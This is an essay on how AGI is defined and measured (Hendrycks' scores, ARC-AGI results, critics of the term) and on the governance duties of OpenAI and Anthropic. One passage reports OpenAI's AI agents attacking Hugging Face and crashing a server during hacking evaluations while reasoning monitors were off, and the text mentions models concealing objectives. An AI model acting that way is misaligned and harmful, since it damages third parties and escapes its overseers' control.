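Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of this. They call their weights one of many reasonable choices, made to favour breadth. They say a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total. A further defence is that the weights don't affect which systems count as AGI, because a score of 100 requires the maximum on every ability. The weights affect only claims about how far along a system is, such as the claim that GPT-5 was 57% of the way there. The total score is therefore the weakest part of the proposal,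 and also the part people are most likely to repeat.

A score of 100 is a higher standard than "a well-educated adult" suggests, because it represents someone who has mastered every dimension tested. Many graduates would lose points on calculus or rhythm.

### Which abilities, and whose tests

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 appraisal of definitions of AGI, credits Hendrycks and colleagues with using a list that psychologists drew up before the argument about AI began. A developer can't pass by excelling only at a favourable selection of abilities. But the appraisal also notes that the choices about how to adapt the tests to machines and weight the results came later, and that covering many abilities is different from coping with unfamiliar conditions. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the list also omits six physical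 or sensory abilities from the 16 broad abilities in a standard version of the theory.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, lists a different ten abilities. Eight are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total score, but the DeepMind list omits it because it depends partly on hardware. The DeepMind list also treats social skill as a separate ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread it across knowledge, vision and reasoning. Both groups drew on the science of human cognition and produced different lists, so the science doesn't determine which abilities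 to include.

Burnell and colleagues also use a different method of measurement, in which the system first takes many tests of each ability. The questions are kept private, and outsiders check the results. A large sample of adults with at least a secondary education then takes the same tests under the same conditions. The resulting profile shows the share of people the system outperforms on each ability, with no total score. This avoids the averaging problem, but the comparison group is weaker than the one in *Levels of AGI*. The median adult has forgotten most school algebra, so a system could be above the median in every ability and still be worse than most people who do a given task for a living.

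Many of the necessary tests did not exist in March 2026. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI* that Google was opening a public contest to fill those gaps.

Tests designed for people may not be meaningful when a machine takes them. Repeating a string of digits is a useful memory test for people because they find it hard. A computer can store a billion digits, so passing the test is little evidence that it will remember a customer's complaint. The groupings of abilities also come from correlations among human scores, and abilities may not cluster the same way in a language model. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many human tests might not measure the intended ability in a machine, and wanted the tests checked before they were used.

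Tools also make abilities harder to measure. If a model can search the web, a history quiz tests its searching more than its memory. Burnell and colleagues still want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use, and they would give the human sample the same tools. They admit that this is a little like calling someone more intelligent for owning a calculator. They present their list of abilities as a starting point, and accept that researchers still have to show that a low score on an ability predicts problems in real work. Until then, the profiles are best read as descriptions of how a system differs from people, and only as rough forecasts of what it will get wrong.

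### ARC-AGI and learning something new

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet raised a different objection to tests of skill. With enough training data, he argued, a developer can get a high score on almost any known task. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, accordingly counts a system as AGI if it can learn every skill that people can learn, and do so "as efficiently as a human can".

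Its first test, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per task. The best program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the tasks, and the winning score in 2024 was 53.5%. In ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, each task combines several rules and takes people about five minutes. Language models without a reasoning stage scored 0% at its launch, according to ARC Prize (2025). The best contest entry that year scored 24%, and the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

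ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces single puzzles with games of several levels. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and a handful of controls, with no rules and no stated goal. The score for each level depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

If people need 10 actions and a model needs 20, the model earns 25% for that level. At 100 actions it earns 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating people. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), states that humans can solve all of the games, but this means at least two of ten testers finished each one. A typical tester may well have got stuck on some.

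The 2026 scores, on games that developers could not see in advance, rose faster than most people would have expected from the first results. The July figure comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard software | Developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
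| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

With the standard software, a model carries forward only the notes it writes and loses its hidden reasoning. Much of the remaining gap therefore seems to come more from limited memory than from an inability to discover rules. The foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard software, and it now publishes both scores.

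The foundation is warier of software written specially for the games. In July, Zeng and colleagues reported a score of about 99% on the public games by having models write each game's rules as a program and test it. Without such help, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on those games at the time. The foundation discounts results of this kind because the public games are easier and the score partly measures the ingenuity of the people who wrote the software. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that many separate engineering improvements helped an open model, running offline on a single graphics card, score 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 contest's public leaderboard.

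When the test came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The foundation maintained this view after Astra's result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the model a step change and acknowledges that it learned the games more efficiently than people, using 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. But the foundation had warned from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most situations in life. Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme classes ARC-AGI as a test of on-the-spot reasoning, and full marks for that whole ability would have raised GPT-5's score only from 57 to 60.

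### When models reach the top of the scale

A high score means less if the developer has trained on similar tasks. The foundation suspects that this happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI. While solving an ARC task, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the colours by the benchmark's number code, which the prompt didn't include. Models can also generate millions of practice tasks, check the answers and train on them, without seeing the hidden questions. The foundation therefore made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones.

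If a test is replaced each time models master it, critics can complain that AGI will always be whatever machines can't yet do. The foundation calls the gap it measures a moving target. Morris and colleagues wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, and Hendrycks and colleagues define the abilities they test by describing tasks, so that graders can switch to better questions as old ones leak. Each group would reply that its definition stays fixed and only the evidence for meeting it changes.

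That is a fair reply as long as people can do the new tasks. If a system can't learn even one ordinary task, that counts against calling it AGI, however many others it has passed. If testers search hard and stop finding such tasks, it is reasonable to conclude that the system qualifies. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, may not fit this pattern because, according to Faisal, it will test the invention of new ideas, which most people seldom manage on demand. A model could fail it and still be able to learn everything an ordinary adult can. The foundation would then have to decide whether "human" in its definition means a typical person or an unusually inventive one.

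## Doing without the term AGI

Some researchers would rather drop the term AGI than keep refining its definition, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has at times seemed to agree. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August he was calling AGI "not a super useful term". Gizmodo places that remark at the start of a wider retreat. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, reported the same cooling elsewhere in the industry.

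Altman went further on the podcast *Sources*, calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", as Information Age reported in September 2026. He said that declaring its arrival would have no significance, but thought that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close. OpenAI still uses the word. In *Built for broad benefit*, published in June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) promised everyone on Earth "a personal AGI" and looked ahead to a "post-AGI world", without defining either.

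### Why critics want to drop it

When researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model in 2023, their critics largely agreed about what the model could do. The dispute, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* recounts, was over whether those abilities counted as general intelligence, so more experiments on the model would not have settled it.

In their May 2025 AI Snake Oil essay *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that better definitions won't help much. Whether a system meets a definition based on its effects, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter, depends on the world as much as on the system. An AI system can't do a medical researcher's job, for example, if society refuses to let it run large experiments on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think society should refuse. A definition based on a system's inner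 workings is hard to apply because nobody can easily observe whether a model understands or plans as people do. A definition based on test scores gives developers a reason to raise the scores whether or not the product becomes more useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor call it a category error to test in a laboratory whether AI outperforms people at their jobs. This claim is too strong for drafting or programming, where graders can compare finished work without knowing who made it. It is more plausible for jobs that depend on permission or trust.

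Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the differences between definitions once mattered less. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead its abilities are "jagged", well above human level at some tasks and well below it at others, so it may meet one definition long before the next. Toner notes that serious people announced AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away.

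Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, argues in Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) that scientists need to evaluate AI's individual capabilities, because some may already be dangerous while others remain weak. If they wait for AGI before looking for danger, they might start too late.

The critics also doubt that AGI will have a clear moment of arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast it with the atomic bomb. Nobody on the Manhattan Project could have mistaken success for failure, and the bomb had an immediate effect on the war. They predicted that AGI would have no such visible threshold, and that a company's announcement of it would give businesses and policymakers nothing to act on. In *agi (disambiguation)*, published on jasmi.news, the writer Jasmine Sun similarly predicted that some company would declare AGI, perhaps after doing well on a set of benchmarks, and that people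 would argue about it online while the outside world looked much the same as the day before.

September 2026 went roughly as they expected. Brockman conceded that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had predicted, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI restricted Astra because of its skill at hacking, a reason that would have applied even if nobody had mentioned AGI.

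Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's economic effects to take decades, with one possible exception. If AI systems could keep improving their own successors, some effects might come suddenly, and Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning of that. But by the usual definitions, AGI and this kind of self-improvement are separate, and neither requires the other. Their essay is therefore compatible with treating self-improvement as an important threshold, as long as it isn't assumed to coincide with AGI.

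Critics also suspect that the term survives because it helps companies raise money, though they disagree about how. Toby Walsh, the Australian AI scientist who doubted the claims for Astra, told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds. Investors valued the company at more than $852 billion, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Sloan (2026), a novelist and programmer, suspects in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* that companies instead benefit from a goal that keeps moving further away, because it always justifies a bit more money and electricity. Sloan therefore proposes declaring AGI on the industry's behalf and asking, "what now?"

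A vague term can serve both strategies, because a company can announce AGI or postpone it when convenient. The promises can also be vague. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who says AGI can solve the world's "root-node problems", such as disease and the search for new energy sources. This doesn't show that the concept is empty, since companies also raise money for clearly defined products. But it is a good reason not to let the companies that profit from the term decide when it applies.

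### AGI as a goal for research

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and 14 colleagues apply these doubts to scientific research. They describe six "traps" in setting research goals. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word assume that they want the same thing. Another is "generality debt", which resembles the technical debt programmers take on when they use a shortcut that someone will have to repair later. Researchers who promise a "general" system put off deciding what it is for.

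Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, including handling many tasks, accepting many kinds of data and coping with material not seen in training. A system may improve in one of these respects but not the others. The paper's most serious scientific criticism is that if researchers don't choose a meaning, no result can count against their claims about generality.

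The remaining traps are bad experimental practice, treating value judgements as technical facts, adopting goals through luck or financial incentives, and excluding other disciplines and communities. Exclusion is the hardest of these to blame on the term AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that even top universities have a fraction of the computing power that companies use, but large models would cost just as much to train if nobody called them steps towards AGI. They recommend that the field pursue many specific goals and let a wider range of people help choose them.

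Defenders of the term can answer that people may share an aim without agreeing exactly when it has been reached. Toner concedes that love and justice are fuzzy concepts too, and that the words still work if listeners understand the direction. Sun calls AGI a Schelling point, a place where people converge without negotiating. The early history supports this. In the 2000s, scattered researchers could see from the word "general" what they had in common, and Goertzel later convened a conference under the name AGI.

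Toner replies that a vague goal is useful only while it is far off. Today's models meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others', so people no longer agree on what working toward AGI means. Sloan draws a different conclusion from the same facts. He argues that the important word is "general", and that language models have been general since GPT-3 in 2020, when one model did better on a wide range of language tasks than models trained for each task separately. His definition is easy to apply, but it means AGI was reached years ago, so it can't give researchers a goal to work toward.

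Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the milder remedy of keeping AGI as a goal and improving its definition, as Google DeepMind tried to do with its levels. They admit they can't rule this out, but their main objection is that people usually want AGI as a goal because they want a single vision for the whole field, which leaves less room for others. They also expect "intelligence" and "general" to keep attracting hype however carefully researchers define them.

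They accept that a strong consensus may become crucial when people have to act together, as on climate change. This point matters more than they suggest, because governments that want to limit dangerous AI also have to act together. But the term AGI would still serve those governments badly, because they could agree more easily on a particular danger, such as a model that can break into well-protected computers unaided.

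*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes the more radical objection that human beings are not general in any strict sense, so an AI system that matched human breadth would not be general either. It proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a better target. The point about human beings is correct, but it is mostly an objection to the name "AGI", since people who want AI with human breadth can keep that goal and call it something else.

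### The companies' substitutes

Companies have their own alternatives to the term "AGI". The table compares how their leaders and founding statements have described each one, and whether an outsider could tell that it had been achieved.

| Term | Ability required | Other properties | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Powerful AI" (Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic) | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Works alone for days or weeks; runs as millions of copies, each faster than a person | Partly, one ability at a time |
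| "Transformative AI" (Anthropic) | None in particular | Changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did | Only afterwards |
| "Personal superintelligence" (Meta) | Beyond human, with no stated measure | Helps each user pursue personal goals | No |
| "Humanist superintelligence" (Microsoft) | Beyond human, mostly in particular fields | Stays within limits and under human control | Partly, one field at a time |
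| "Safe superintelligence" (Safe Superintelligence) | Beyond human, with no stated measure | Safe | No |
| "AGI" (Elon Musk, founder of xAI) | Smarter than the smartest human | None | Only with an agreed set of tests |

Amodei's preferred term, "powerful AI", has the most detailed definition. According to jasmi.news, he avoids "AGI" because he finds it too "religious" and too "sci-fi". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines powerful AI as a system that can, among other things, prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and write difficult software from scratch. Mathematicians know which theorems were unsolved, and AI systems have since proved some of them, but critics are unlikely to agree on whether a novel is extremely good.

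Narayanan and Kapoor object that Amodei's description conflates capability, which belongs to the system, with power, which people give it. A system needs only capability to prove a theorem, but to order materials or direct experiments it also needs someone to give it access to suppliers and laboratories. If a model's owner kept it offline, it would lack half of the listed properties without being any less capable, so anyone checking a model against the description would have to test its abilities and inspect its permissions separately.

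Anthropic's mission statement uses "transformative AI", although its legal purpose refers to "advanced AI". The best-known definition of transformative AI came from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, which defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy deliberately left open which human abilities such a system might lack. The definition suits a funder that cares about consequences, and it avoids the argument about intelligence. It is less suitable for regulators, who need to act before such a transition happens.

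Several other companies prefer the term "superintelligence", usually with an adjective. Meta's adjective, "personal", describes whom the system serves and sets no level of capability. Microsoft's version is easier to test in a particular field such as medical diagnosis, because doctors can work through the same cases as the system, but no single test can settle for good whether a system remains under human control. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, announced in 2024 that a safe superintelligence would be its only product, but its founding statement defined neither "safe" nor "superintelligence".

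Musk has kept the term AGI but used it for a system smarter than any person, which others would call superintelligence. A system that performs at the median of skilled adults would be a Competent AGI on Google DeepMind's scale but not AGI by Musk's definition.

Toner suggests "superintelligence" for people who want to say that AI still has a long way to go, because it is still distant enough to indicate a direction. One of her readers replied that misleading definitions of that word had already begun to appear, and the companies' usage partly supports this. When people expect AI to bring a sudden change, Toner would rather they name the event they expect to cause it, such as the full automation of AI research or AI no longer needing people to supply its energy and chips.

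OpenAI has set itself a goal of this kind. Altman and Pachocki wrote that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing "a significant fraction" of the company's research alongside its staff. This is easier to check than AGI because it specifies an activity and a date. Someone would still have to decide what fraction is significant, and OpenAI holds most of the records.

### Laws and official statements

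The duties in the EU AI Act, and in the California and New York laws on frontier models, do not depend on whether a model is AGI. The legislators had good reasons to leave the term out. A company needs to know before it acts whether a rule applies to it, and courts are reluctant to punish people under a rule they could not have understood. A duty that began at AGI would also give developers a reason to deny having reached it. Because a model's abilities can be uneven, it could help someone carry out a serious attack while still failing half the tests on a list of human abilities.

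Congress has used the term in planning, where it does less harm. On 31 July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), which would have required the Secretary of Defense to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The annual defence law for 2026, which took effect on 18 December 2025, included the provision but renamed the committee the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee". According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the Secretary had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

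The committee's name no longer mentions AGI, but its work still covers it. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described a panel that would study the military implications of AGI and other advanced AI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, explain that its members will form Pentagon policy on how to evaluate and govern such systems. Lawfare notes that they must also forecast the development of AI and assess what adversaries are doing. ETO, a project that tracks AI legislation, summarises the committee's subject as advanced systems, "including those approaching artificial general intelligence". An imprecise definition is tolerable here because officials can plan for several versions of AGI at once, and no company breaks the law if they plan for the wrong one.

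Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal tried to define superintelligence in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill of September 2025 that would make developers submit advanced systems to federal testing. The bill describes an artificial superintelligence as a system that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and may be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control. Examiners could test for long autonomous work and, with more difficulty, for performance across most tasks. Self-modification would be much harder to prove or rule out, because the bill's condition concerns what a system might do.

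The bill sets a low bar for "superintelligence", since many people would call a system that merely matched humans at most cognitive tasks AGI. But the senators applied the duty to submit to testing to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not they meet this definition.

In the autumn of 2026 the American government began to use "super intelligence" in the names of its own projects. In September it announced a "super intelligence" dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. Neither name is tied to a threshold. In both, the phrase seems to mean advanced AI in general, since existing models can cause incidents and an AI task force has work to do before any system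 surpasses human intelligence.

Loose terms do little harm in the title of a task force or a diplomatic dialogue, but they would do much more in a treaty. If the United States and China agreed to limit superintelligence without defining it, either government could sign and keep building any system it chose to call something else.

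## What the companies' safety missions promise

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI's purpose refers to AGI and Anthropic's to "advanced AI", so terms too loose for a treaty are already part of directors' legal duties. How much those duties require depends on which document contains the wording and who can sue to enforce it.

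### OpenAI's mission in its tax forms

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and American nonprofits describe their missions each year in a public tax form. Gioino (2026) reviewed OpenAI's forms for 2016 to 2024 in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* and found six different wordings of the mission.

| Tax years | Mission | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | To "advance digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, with no need to make a financial return | First version, with a promise to share plans and capabilities openly |
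| 2018–2019 | The same | Drops the promise of openness |
| 2020 | The same | Minor edits |
| 2021 | To build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | OpenAI will develop and deploy safe AI itself; before, it wanted to "help the world build" it |
| 2022–2023 | To build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Adds "safely" |
| 2024 | To "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Drops "safely" and the phrase about financial return |

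The word "safely" was a late addition to the mission statement on OpenAI's tax forms and appeared on only two of them, although earlier forms had also mentioned safe AI. The phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" had been there from the beginning, and its removal is the bigger change. In late 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional business. OpenAI filed the form with the new wording a year later, around the time it completed that restructuring.

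Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, takes the edit as an explicit signal that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). He adds that it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards to account for safety if their mission doesn't mention it. OpenAI, quoted by Gioino, explained that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal" of benefiting humanity, which it planned to do mainly by trying to build safe AGI and sharing the benefits.

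OpenAI's explanation has some merit, because the "new" wording was already in its Charter in 2018, four years before "safely" entered the tax forms. A tax form also only describes a mission. The nonprofit's legal purpose is in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it filed with Delaware. The Delaware Department of Justice, in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), describes the mission as including the safe development of AGI. But OpenAI's explanation doesn't account for the missing phrase about financial return.

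### The Charter and the 2026 principles

In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of its principles. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) compares it with the company's 2018 Charter. The mission is the same in both, but the Charter is almost entirely about AGI, while in the new statement AGI is one part of a broader plan to put AI in as many hands as possible. Altman had written on a personal blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring.

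The two documents differ most on competition. In the Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stages of AGI development could become a race with too little time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with and start helping any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The 2026 principles leave out this promise. They describe OpenAI working with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further, so the decision to slow down would be made jointly.

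Desmarais concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside. However, the Charter containing that promise was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates. OpenAI has also agreed with the state of California to publish the Charter as the principles by which it will carry out its mission. But Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) concludes that the promise doesn't legally bind the company, because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation.

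Even if the promise were binding, it would leave a great deal to OpenAI's judgement, because the Charter doesn't assign anyone outside the company to decide whether a rival is value-aligned and how close it is to AGI. OpenAI could also argue that the promise has lapsed, because it covers a project that nears AGI before OpenAI does, and Brockman has already welcomed the world to the "AGI era" with one of OpenAI's own models.

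### The duty to consider only the mission

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the business and having the nonprofit run charitable projects in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities in their states and pressed for a different plan. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose a revised version in return for 20 commitments from OpenAI. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the new public benefit corporation and has the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors.

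The most important commitment is in the eighth paragraph of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders" or anything else.

Suppose that a new model has narrowly passed its safety tests, and that three more months of testing would cost $5 billion in sales. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the lost sales against the danger to the public. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider the lost sales. They could still release the model at once by arguing that it will help sick people or that delay would let a less careful rival take the lead, because both arguments are about benefit to humanity. The duty limits the reasons directors may use but leaves the decision to them. Ebrahim's complaint about the missing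 word matters most here, because a mission that mentioned safety would make the argument about rivals harder to use.

The memorandum supports this duty by requiring a contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, a right of approval over the company's actions on safety. The committee can halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, and the nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting.

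Not For Private Gain called this outcome a substantial improvement on the first proposal but still contrary to the charity's purpose. On matters other than safety and security, such as lobbying, the mission no longer comes before profit. Other shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a financial reason to prefer speed.

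The restructuring also removed a provision that depended on AGI. OpenAI had earlier reserved AGI technologies "for the Nonprofit to govern" and excluded them from Microsoft's licence, so that it could decline to sell AGI if withholding it would be better for humanity. Under the new structure, the arrival of AGI gives the nonprofit no additional powers. Six months after the restructuring, OpenAI and Microsoft also removed the AGI trigger from their contract.

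### The first year of the duty

Critics doubted from the start that the nonprofit would use its powers. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has since come from Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. He testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He reported no resistance from the company. The public doesn't know which models these were or what the committee was worried about.

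The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was the harder test. Not For Private Gain's September report describes the decisions OpenAI's staff made beforehand. On 27 June they connected suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the AI agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its hacking evaluations. The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on those evaluations. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed it.

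For these reasons the report rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission. "Potentially" is right because, although the record shows poor judgement, the duty binds directors, and employees seem to have made most of these decisions. A breach would require directors to have considered money or some other interest as well. Only minutes, emails or testimony could show that, and nobody outside the company knows whether the safety committee even heard about the earlier incidents.

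The report's complaint about staffing is stronger, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The safety committee consists of part-time board members, and the campaigners found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help the committee oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". A few part-time directors seem unlikely to be able to check the work of one of the world's largest AI developers without their own staff.

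The boards also overlap almost completely, so most of the nonprofit's directors are supervising themselves. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. In early September the campaigners complained that it had not. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the nonprofit that month appointed Paul Christiano, who attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. His appointment appears to meet the requirement. The company's first annual public report on its progress towards the mission was due around the end of October.

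The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI ended without a ruling on whether the company had abandoned its mission. Musk, who had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years, accused OpenAI and Altman of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

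### Anthropic's purpose and its two controlling shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company first sold shares to the public in November 2026, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining "advanced AI" responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. This wording does not refer to AGI or set a threshold for "advanced", so the purpose applies without anyone at Anthropic having to decide whether a milestone has been reached.

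Anthropic's directors must balance this purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. An Anthropic director who is deciding whether to delay a model may therefore consider the lost revenue, but an OpenAI director may not. OpenAI's duty is stricter on paper, while Anthropic relies more on who is chosen as a director.

Two special shares determine that choice, and neither has any claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, uses one to elect four of the seven directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that public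 shareholders share the remaining 49.9% of the vote, however many shares they own. A fund that bought every share on the market would still lose any vote on which most of the founders agreed. If the founders can't agree, their share follows the public vote, and it disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

This arrangement protects the mission from investors who want higher profits. It offers less protection against the founders, who helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls the reliance on five individuals "a gamble of sorts" on their character. Frazier also had not seen an explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model.

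In October 2026 the trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may suit the Trust's formal job of picking directors, but those directors will eventually have to judge technical evidence about dangerous models.

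The Trust also needs to fill all four of its seats to hold a majority on the board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one was vacant in early October, leaving three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the power to break ties.

The Trust's power is also limited. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. The agreement that governs the Trust was not public when loops described the structure, so outsiders could not check what it would take to dissolve the Trust. It therefore deserves less confidence as a safeguard than it would if its terms were public.

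*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic used about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its S-1 filing to warn investors about risks. These risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and models that get better at concealing their objectives. The clearest conflict between the company's principles and its income is its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War later labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warns in the filing that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" and put off customers, whoever wins in court.

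The dispute is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than any statement of purpose, because it cost the company business. The risk factors do not commit Anthropic to anything. A company that has warned investors about a danger is harder to sue for misleading them when the danger arrives, and it remains free to choose profit next time. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, apparently to sound like a normal company. He reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too.

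### The other developers

Most of the other leading developers state an aim without giving their directors a special duty to pursue it.

| Developer | Stated aim | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation |
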